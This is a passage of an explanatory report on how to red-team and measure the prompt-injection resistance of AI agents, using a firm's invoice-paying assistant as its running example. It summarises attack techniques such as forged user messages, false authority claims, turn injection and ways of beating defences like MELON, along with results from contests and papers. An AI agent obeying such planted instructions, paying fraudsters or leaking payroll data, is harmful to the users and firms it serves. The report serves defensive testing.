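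HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear on whether such access counts as a data breach that the firm must report, and that a clear authorization may help to distinguish research from a breach. The firm's authorization helps with its own records, but not with those of an outsider who authorized nothing. The firm should get legal advice on outsiders' records before the test, since some reporting deadlines are short.

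Those responsible for a test should tell the people whose systems or data it affected, even if those people noticed nothing. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organizations on 27 July. The two it initially reached had not detected the intrusions, some of which dated from April. By September it had notified everyone affected by all four incidents. It published one transcript but held back others to protect the organizations.

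The firm's contract should name who will notify outsiders affected by the test, because testers and client may each expect the other to do it. If the assistant emails a real supplier during the test, the supplier needs to know which message was false, what information it exposed, whether the testers have deleted their copies, and whom to call. It needs to know this quickly, before its staff change a bank account number because of the message.

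## How hard should the testers try?

With the permissions in place, the 400-person firm knows what testers may do to its invoice assistant, but not how long they should keep trying. One testing company might paste a known attack into a few invoices and finish in an afternoon. Another might spend a month writing new attacks for this assistant alone. Both would be staying within the scope, but experiments since 2025 suggest they could easily reach opposite verdicts.

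### What each kind of attack costs

The cheapest option is a fixed suite, a set of tasks and attacks that software runs and scores. *AgentDojo*, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is a leading suite for agents. It simulates an office workspace, a travel booking system, the chat program Slack and a bank. Each test pairs an ordinary user task with an indirect injection. In the Slack setting, for example, the user might want a summary of a colleague's article, while the attacker wants the messages from every channel posted on an outside website. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

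A fixed test suite repeats the same attacks, so it soon becomes too easy for new models. It can still expose a weak model, but it can barely distinguish between strong ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 models on a modified version of the AgentDojo suite. The only attack was a message that posed as the user and asked the agent to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of 949 tries against each of five models, and never against two of those. Against Inkling 1T, the weakest model, it succeeded in 43.4% of tries, but this fell to 1.1% when Reflection added a short standing instruction to ignore commands in tool outputs. Reflection warns that these figures measure resistance to one fixed attack, not to an attacker who adapts.

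Human experts cost far more, but they can watch how the agent reacts and try a new story when one fails. Reflection bought 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming while it developed Beam, but those hours went to subjects such as weapons and privacy rather than planted instructions.

A public competition spreads the work across many people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes, which is less than ten cents per attempt. The organizers also had to build 44 simulated workplaces and provide experts to settle appeals. A crowd tries things that a small team wouldn't think of, but entrants choose their own targets, so some targets get much more attention than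 others.

Testers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack. The attack model writes an attack, receives the target's response and a score, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attack model had five rounds to improve each attack, and the researchers ran 32 such sessions per task. An attack model can make thousands of attempts without supervision, but it learns to raise its score, and a high-scoring attack may do no harm. Against one defence, the model learned to keep repeating a phrase, which scored well but didn't show how strong the defence was. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

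### How harder tests change the verdict

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), describes an early experiment on tester effort. The target was an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a criminal may not need to know much about a particular victim's systems.

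CAISI also tested whether repeating the same attacks would make them more likely to succeed. It chose five goals for the attacker, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try per attack to 80% with 25 tries, although nobody had changed the attacks. Some attacks must still have failed on all 25 tries.

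Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but harder tests have kept overturning good results. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never worked. The team chose the method most likely to beat each defence, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to give the request more weight. AgentDojo's own attacks beat such defences as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search, in which a language model keeps rewriting its most promising attempts, beat this one more than 95% of the time.

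Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls both times. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with its full design. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants. On a set of problems that both the entrants and the search attempted, the search solved 69% and the entrants collectively solved all of them. This compares many people with one program, so a single expert might not have done better than the search.

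*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) found a similar gap with a newer model. The researchers tested an email assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had asked it only to read and summarize mail. Ordinary emails that claimed some authority made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had a second copy of the model write the emails and revise them after each failure, in three runs of up to 15 emails. At least one email worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. The first email was enough in 61.4% of cases, so tailoring the attack mattered more than repeating it. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt, which a real outsider might lack.

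The 2025 competition shows how much a few extra tries can raise the measured failure rate. Its organizers picked 4,700 strong attacks from the entries and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios after ten.

Gray Swan's next big contest, in late 2025, had a harder goal. In most scenarios, entrants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until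 the end, so entrants showed no sign of running out of attacks. They had more information than most criminals would, including the conversation so far and the exact tool call they needed to cause.

The model that testers practise on also matters. When the organizers reran the attacks that had beaten Opus, 44% to 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A testing company that developed its attacks on weaker models could therefore miss vulnerabilities in a strong product. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist the known fixed attacks.

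Gray Swan held more rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It trains an attack model called Shade on techniques from its contests, and Reflection AI hired Gray Swan to test Beam. Shade planted instructions in 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one did. In the fixed test, attacks had succeeded against Beam only 3.1% of the time, or 0.3% with the standing instruction. The two tests used different scenarios and surrounding software, so effort doesn't explain the whole gap. Shade had trained against Claude models, so an attacker trained on Beam might do better.

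### The wording of the instructions

Two teams with the same budget can find different things if their instructions differ. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what counted as harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

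To measure the effect, the researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them to target three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. This gave 45 versions. The same model followed each version to write 100 attacks, which it used on five chat models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

Instructions that included examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm led to success less often than those that didn't (15.1% compared with 18.7%). Short and long instructions both led to successful attacks more often than medium ones. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). If a report lists few problems of one kind, that may therefore be partly because of what the testers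 were told to look for.

No people took part in the experiment, and none of the targets was an agent with tools. The results on examples and definitions are weaker than the rest because those features came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues got the same patterns when they repeated the work with a more advanced model. Human testers are unlikely to ignore their instructions, but nobody should apply these percentages to them.

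For the invoice assistant, the instruction "make it pay an account that nobody has confirmed" would focus the testers on the firm's main worry, while "make it misbehave" might reveal harms the firm hadn't considered. The firm can use both because the scope reserves two days for the testers' own goals, as long as it keeps the instructions with the results.

### A fixed budget, or none

A fixed budget of hours, tries and money helps a buyer compare results. If testers spent two days on April's version of the assistant and ten days on May's, a worse result in May might only mean that they tried harder. A limit also helps distinguish models that would all fail eventually. Every model in the late-2025 contest failed, but the most vulnerable failed 17 times as often per attempt as the most resistant. CAISI argues that such differences can help users understand the risks of the models they might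 adopt.

Nasr and colleagues object that real attackers don't agree to a limit. They wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could beat it in 24 hours. Sellers could also tune their products to a published limit. If testers always stopped at 200 tries, a company could make its product survive 200 and no more.

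Yet their own contest suggests that the effort an attack takes is worth measuring. Entrants beat MELON, but it lowered the share of submissions that worked for five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. In that case, a fraudster would need about 250 emails per success instead of nine, and someone might notice. The measure is noisy, though. With another defence, PromptGuard, the share rose for five of six models. A filter shouldn't help an attacker, so the entrants had probably learned more or tried harder.

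Hours are an awkward unit for a testing budget because how much testers can achieve in an hour changes. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site with a $300,000 round on indirect prompt injection, its largest yet. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled entrants in the first contest, in 2024, could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical expertise, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Job titles don't reliably identify those people, since the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne.

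However, automation may make testing much faster. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that assembles attacks from more than 45 methods after a tester states the goal in plain language. The three researchers say it cuts weeks of work to hours. They work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, and their case study attacked a chat model rather than an agent. But if the claim is even roughly right, 40 hours of testing will soon include many more attacks.

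The right budget also depends on what the attacker could gain, which may be much more than one firm's $480. If a thousand firms use the same assistant, an attack perfected on a private copy could bring in $480,000. The seller should therefore test much harder than any single customer could afford to.

### Effort in tiers

A tiered standard could give each side part of what it wants. In the sketch below, the limit of 200 tries comes from Gray Swan's test of Beam, and the other numbers are illustrative.

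| Tier | Attacker it represents | Minimum effort | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | A criminal who copies published attacks | A fixed suite, with ten tries per goal | After every update |
| Standard | A fraudster who practises on a private copy | Attacks revised for this product, with 200 automated tries per goal and 40 hours of expert work | Before purchase, then every year |
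| Open-ended | A well-funded group that could rob many customers | No limit on tries before the end date, full knowledge of the defences, and both experts and attack models | Before release, for any agent that moves money or reads private mail |

The basic and standard tiers are repeatable enough to show whether a new version is weaker than the last. The open-ended tier follows Nasr and colleagues' rule that testers should try as hard as they can to break the defence. If they fail, the seller can report what the testers spent and what they knew, but can't claim that no attack exists.

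Sellers would be tempted to pass only the basic tier and advertise the product as "tested". Naming the tier wherever the result appears would make that harder. The numbers would also need regular updates as attack tools improve. The 400-person firm could reasonably pay for a standard-tier test of the product as the firm has configured it, and ask the seller for the results of an open-ended test.

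### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

All of these tests check whether an attacker can take control of the agent. Testers can also assume an attacker already has control and check how much damage they could do. They take over the assistant's account in the staging copy, bypass the model, and send orders directly to its tools. The payment limit, the mail filter and the bank's checks then have to stop the harm without the model's judgement. Jacob Kaplan-Moss's alternative to tricking staff, in which a volunteer hands over their login, also assumes the attacker already has access.

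Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian provide an argument for testing this way. Suppose the cleaning contractor changes banks and sends an email saying so. On another day, a fraudster sends an email that looks the same. If the assistant can't check the claim, it has the same information in both cases, so it pays the new account with the same probability *p*. It will pay the fraudster with probability *p* and fail to pay the real contractor with probability 1 − *p*. Training can change *p*, but it can't make both errors rare.

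The argument is weaker than the paper's title may suggest, because it applies only when the assistant can't tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved such situations will always exist. Proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user or a check against outside records can distinguish the two cases. The firm's call-back rule already provides such a check for changes of bank details. The two researchers expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision. For now, the argument is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, though it doesn't justify giving up on improving it.

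A test that assumes the assistant is already compromised takes little effort, and its result depends little on how inventive the testers are. Suppose the firm has no daily limit on the total of payments below the $500 approval limit. Testers could send 100 payments of $499 in a few minutes, for a loss of $49,900, without breaking the approval rule. They might also find that the assistant can read the payroll manager's mail, which it doesn't need for paying invoices. Because the test didn't rely on the model, these findings would still hold after a model update, but not after a change to the permissions.

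The test doesn't measure how likely a hijacking is, so it can't distinguish a model that is hijacked by one planted email in ten from one that is hijacked by one in 10,000. It may also exaggerate the damage, because a hijacked model doesn't necessarily carry out every order. CAISI found that some of the attacker's goals succeeded much more often than others. But the test can also understate the damage, because a hijacked assistant could write a manager a persuasive reason to approve a large payment. To catch that, testers would need to show such messages to the managers as well as send orders to the tools.

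The firm should probably run this test first. If it shows that the firm could lose $49,900 in an afternoon, a daily cap of $2,000 would remove most of that risk before anyone spends a month trying to fool the model. The testers can then work on risks a cap can't fix, such as an email that gets the assistant to forward the payroll file.

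## What can a tester claim to have covered?

Suppose the testers spend 40 hours trying to make the invoice assistant forward the payroll file, and it never does. The seller wants to advertise it as "fully tested against prompt injection". That could mean the testers tried every category on a list of attacks, that they tried every channel through which an outsider's text can reach the assistant, or that the remaining risk is below some level. These are separate claims, and the firm can learn how often to expect a loss only from the one about risk.

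### Every category, every channel

Testers can claim to have covered every category after one attempt at each. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an automated attacker with 9 categories of risk and 12 attack strategies. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy. But the risks and strategies form 108 pairs, and in one of the two groups of attacks it had reached little more than 65 of them. At the 400-person firm, testers might use a forged order from the boss to go after a payment, and hidden white text to go after the payroll file. They could then claim to have covered both tricks and both harms without ever trying the forged order on the payroll file.

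A coverage claim also depends on which list the tester uses. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, separate the attacker's technique (how the planted text is built) from the channel that delivers it and the goal it serves. Their list of techniques, PIAtlas, has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, including claims of authority, fake error messages and instructions in another language. The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP categories mostly describe what goes wrong, so a tester could cover many of them with the same technique. The usual test suites for agents don't solve this, because they use only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes, according to Damianakis and Psounis. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) compared the targets and techniques in three well-known suites, including AgentDojo, and found that no two shared any combination of target and technique.

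Even a strong attacker with a free choice of techniques can neglect one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 tries at each scenario in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood the attacks in 36%.

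A claim to have covered a channel is easy to check against the scope, which lists every channel into the product. The claim also needs to include the number of attempts on each channel, because the same model can be strong in one setting and weak in another. VentureBeat reported this difference for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. A seller who tested only the coding environment could truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

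### What a clean result proves

A test with no successes can support a claim about risk if the tries are independent and each has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that *n* tries all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 clean tries, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 tries would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

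The table applies the bound to 10,000 exposures a day, counting one exposure each time an assistant reads a planted message. A single firm would rarely see that many, but a seller with a thousand customers would if each customer had ten a day.

| Tries, all clean | 95% upper bound | Hijacks a day that the result still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
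| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the real number of hijacks may be zero. But a seller that saw no hijacks in 300 tries can't rule out 100 a day.

Real tests are often smaller than the one in the table's second row. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent try, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. That is a very good result for a browser agent, but a 2% success rate might still attract a criminal who could reach a million users.

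Medicine has used this calculation for decades. When nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, safety staff report 3/*n* as the upper limit on the risk, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the full formula over 3/*n* because the full formula also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, 300 clean tries give an upper limit of 1.5%.

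*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm, a question that applies equally well to agents. For the invoice assistant, a thorough search means checking its memory as well as its payments. Testers should also leave out of their results any try in which the assistant never opened the planted email, because the mail filter or luck stopped the attack before it could test the assistant's resistance.

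### Why the bound fails against a real attacker

The bound describes the average attack from the testers' source, but a criminal picks the best one. Suppose that one in every thousand emails the testers might write fools the assistant every time, and the rest never do. If the testers send 300 randomly chosen emails, there is a 74% chance that all of them fail (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The testers would then report a bound of 1%, which is correct because the average success rate is 0.1%. But a fraudster who practises on a private copy of the assistant until one email works will send only that email, and it will succeed every time.

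Testers also have less evidence when their tries resemble one another. If the 300 tries are ten emails sent 30 times each, and the assistant reacts the same way to every copy of an email, the testers have only ten pieces of evidence, and the bound for ten clean tries is 26%. The graphical-interface results for Opus 4.6 show that real tries can be far from independent. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 98% after 20 tries. It was only 78.6% after 200, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others.

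A clean result may also mean that the attacks were out of date. In *ASPIRE* (2026), three existing attack methods succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on recent strong models. The paper's own method found as many as 96 distinct combinations of harm, attack method and setting. A tester who used only the existing methods would have had almost no successful attacks to report.

Testers can still give the bound a clear meaning by writing a pool of attacks before the test that combines techniques, channels and goals. They then draw attacks from the pool at random and run each on a fresh copy of the assistant. The bound applies to that pool. Adaptive attacks belong on a separate line of the report that gives the effort and the outcome but no bound.

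### More successes, weaker defence

A long list of successful attacks can mislead as much as a test that finds none. Model developers train their models on the attacks that red-teaming finds, and "trained on thousands of successful attacks" sounds like wide coverage. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that a buyer should wonder how many of those attacks were distinct.

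*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write planted instructions. The tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, with 7,132 successful attacks in total. RL-Hammer did so on 33.39% of the tasks, with 4,282 successful attacks.

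The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. One was a fixed text that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two were automated searches that revised their attacks, with up to about 250 tries per task. Each copy's score was its worst result across the three attacks.

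The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection had the weaker defence. Attacks hijacked 19 of its 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. He et al. repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. The two methods were reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack, and imitation, in which the model copies recorded runs with no attack.

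| Model and training method | Worst result after RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst result after PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith collected more attacks on both models but gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Imitation cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B could finish from 40% to about 16%. This may partly explain why it looks safer in the table, because an agent that gives up early is hard to hijack.

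He and colleagues think the larger collection helped so little because many of its attacks repeated a few techniques. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use that trick everywhere. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

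To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, then reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of attacks to which the tools had never been exposed. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20. The score for PISmith's collection stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds.

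PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own tool, earns extra reward for successes that the known techniques don't explain, and it reached about 0.60. It collected the most successes on Qwen3-4B (8,299) and also gave the strongest defence in all four setups, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, its worst result was 20%.

The study is small, with 40 tasks and two models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The researchers chose the tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail. Outside the first row of the table, the gaps are only one or two tasks, and even a gap of eight could be partly luck. The tools also differed in how they sampled tasks, and nobody checked the ratings of techniques against human judgement. He and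 colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause. Their results are good evidence that the number of successes is a poor measure of coverage, but weaker evidence that a bigger collection makes a defence worse.

*AutoPI* provides evidence that more successes don't necessarily mean wider coverage. On the model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's main rival, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as AutoPI did. But more than 99% of the rival's successes included a claim of authority, and together they used 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 for AutoPI. The comparison favours AutoPI because AutoPI builds its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over the best of its rivals shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

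### Estimating what nobody has found

Testers who sort their successes by technique can also estimate how much they have missed, using the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many insect species a rainforest survey missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their statistics to software testing, treating program behaviours as species.

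The testers count their successes, *N*, and the techniques that appear exactly once among them, *f*₁. The chance that the next success uses a new technique is about *f*₁/*N*. If the testers have 120 successes and six techniques appear only once, the estimate is 6/120, or 5%. If they set aside one of those 120 successes at random, the chance that its technique is missing from the other 119 is also 6 in 120, because only the six techniques that appear once would be missing. The next success should have roughly the same chance of using a technique missing from the 120.

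The 5% is the chance that a successful try uses a new technique. The testers may have found far fewer than 95% of all techniques, because hundreds of very rare ones could together make up that 5%. If 4% of all tries succeed, the chance that the next try succeeds with a new technique is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%.

The estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for a bound on its error. For 120 successes at 95% confidence, the bound is 47 percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points would take more than 10,000 successes. The bound has to hold even in the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller, but "about 5%" is only a rough guide.

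The answer depends on what counts as a different technique. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the same estimate to ideas in text and found that nearly every item counted as new when the groupings were very fine. The same 120 successes that give an estimate of 5% could give one near 100% if testers treat each wording as a separate technique, and might give zero if they use only the six broad classes in PIAtlas. Testers should therefore choose their list of techniques before the test and name it in the report.

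An adversarial test also violates the estimate's main assumption, that each success is an independent draw from an unchanging source. Testers build new attacks on old ones, so their successes are related. A tool that gets stuck on three techniques could even get the best possible estimate, 0%, because if all three appear many times in 120 successes, none appears exactly once. Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well for AFL, a program that generates test inputs and builds on the interesting ones, in runs that added up to 8.2 months. The bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. But AFL produces an enormous number of inputs, and a red team may have only 120 successes.

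The more serious difficulty is that a criminal may use different methods from the testers, or deliberately look for whatever they are likely to have overlooked. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that the estimate's meaning depends on who does the sampling. Reports from ordinary users can predict what the next ordinary user will meet, and a testing program's results can predict what that program will find next. The red team's 5% similarly predicts the red team's next success, so it may not hold for a criminal.

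A second team can provide a better check, as long as it hasn't seen the first team's findings. If nine of the second team's 30 successful attacks use techniques missing from the first team's list, then for similar attackers, the chance that a successful attack uses an unlisted technique is about 30%, not 5%. Using a second team costs more, but it measures how much a stranger can find, which is what matters.

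### How long a claim lasts

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate a snapshot, valid only for the software as tested. Test results for an agent have the same limit, but different changes to the agent weaken different claims.

| Change | What lapses | What it takes to renew the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Everything | The full test, including new adaptive attacks |
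| New tool or permission | The channel claim, if the tool brings in outside text, and the risk bound for any harm the tool could cause | Attacks through the new tool, alone and in combination with the old ones |
| New system prompt | The risk bound | A fresh random draw from the pool, plus attacks revised for the new wording |
| None | Nothing at first, but the list of techniques goes out of date | New techniques as they appear, and a full test after a year |

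It is unsafe to treat an old result as a minimum for a new model, even if the seller says the new model is more resistant. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case at Anthropic in which training Claude to recognize instructions planted in tool output improved its resistance to them, but left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in.

The old bound also stops applying if the seller retrains the assistant on the testers' findings, because the retrained version is a new target. He et al. acknowledge that one round of attacks and training can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained model. Changing the prompt can matter just as much. Adding one short instruction made Inkling 1T resist a fixed attack almost every time, and accidentally removing such an instruction could undo that gain.

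A claim can also go out of date when the product stays the same, because attackers keep finding new techniques. Google has internal and external programs that look for new kinds of attack on its Workspace assistant and catalogue them. A test that covered "every known technique" when it was run won't have covered the ones added since. The one-year limit in the table is a convention that matches the yearly standard-tier test. Researchers haven't measured how quickly results go out of date, and a firm whose assistant moves large sums might prefer a three-month limit.

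### A statement the firm could defend

The table compares two ways to describe the same test of the mail-and-payments assistant. The figures are invented.

| Subject | Indefensible | Defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | "Our AI assistant" | A staging copy, 5–15 April 2027, with the provider's release of 1 March, system prompt version 14, and the mail and injection filters on |
| Attacker | "Hackers" | An outsider who can send email, publish web pages and practise on a private copy |
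| Categories | "Every known attack" | All 34 PIAtlas techniques, each tried for both goals: a payment to an unconfirmed account, and payroll data sent outside |
| Channels | "All inputs" | Email subject, sender name, body and attachments, and web pages, with at least 50 tries each. We did not test replies from a supplier's hijacked mailbox. |
| Payroll data | "100% blocked" | No successes in 300 attacks drawn at random from a pool we wrote beforehand. The 95% upper bound for that pool is 1%. Another 40 hours of adaptive attacks also failed, but we can't give a bound for an attacker who chooses or revises attacks. |
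| Payments | "Thousands of attacks survived" | 120 successes in 3,000 adaptive tries, using 17 techniques, six of them only once. The chance that our next success would use a new technique is roughly 5%. Another team might find more. |
| Expiry | None | On any change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or safeguards, and otherwise on 15 April 2028 |

"Thousands of attacks survived" is literally true, since 2,880 of the 3,000 tries failed, but it is indefensible because it omits the 120 payments to the wrong account. The seller could block the 17 techniques and ask the testers to try again. If the testers repeated only the old attacks, a clean result would show that the fixes worked against those attacks. To claim that payments are safer in general, the seller would need a new statement for the repaired version, based on tests with attacks that its engineers hadn't seen when they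 wrote the fixes.

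## When can two vendors' results be compared?

Suppose the 400-person firm is choosing between two invoice assistants, and the sellers have honestly published attack success rates of 2% for the first and 9% for the second. The sellers may have measured different things, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show that the first assistant is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often fail because the rates measure different things. Their examples are jailbreaks of chat models, but tests of agents have the same problems.

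### The same quantity, measured accurately

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their reasoning from clinical trials. A trial might find that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these rates to estimate what would happen to future patients. Comparing the rates makes sense if the quantities they estimate are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the trial measures each one accurately (measurement validity). A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't make two-year survival on the new treatment comparable with three-year survival on the standard one.

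The threat model defines what an attack success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues divide the threat model into success criteria (what counts as harm), goals (what attackers want, and how common each aim is) and conditions (what the attacker knows, has and may do). The one-page scope for the invoice assistant already covers most of this.

Changing one part of a test can change the attack success rate even if the product stays the same. Suppose an assistant gives in to 20% of attacks aimed at payments and 2% of attacks aimed at payroll data. A vendor who divides the attacks equally between the two will report a rate of 11%, while a vendor who aims 90% of them at payroll data will report 3.8%.

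A real test can only approximate the threat model. It uses a short list of goals to represent everything attackers might want, and it relies on a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study's list of 160 prompts that supposedly asked chat models to break AI companies' usage policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Yet the original study reported success rates above 80% in this category as a weakness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A test of agents would make the same mistake if it counted a planted email as a successful hijack when the email only made the assistant add a harmless greeting to its summary.

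### One try or hundreds

Testers often report "attack success rate" as the share of goals they reached rather than the share of attacks that worked. If one of 100 attempts at a goal works, they may count the goal as reached.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an extreme case in a study of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study's own jailbreak method scored 89%. It left each harmful prompt unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model chooses words. It collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring program picked the answer that looked most like a success. GCG, a rival method, scored 31%. It took 500 steps to build a string of characters to add to each prompt, but collected only one answer to the final version.

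The study concluded that its own method was more effective than GCG, but it compared the best of 392 answers from its method with a single answer from GCG. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would try 392 of the strings GCG built during its run and count a success if any of them worked.

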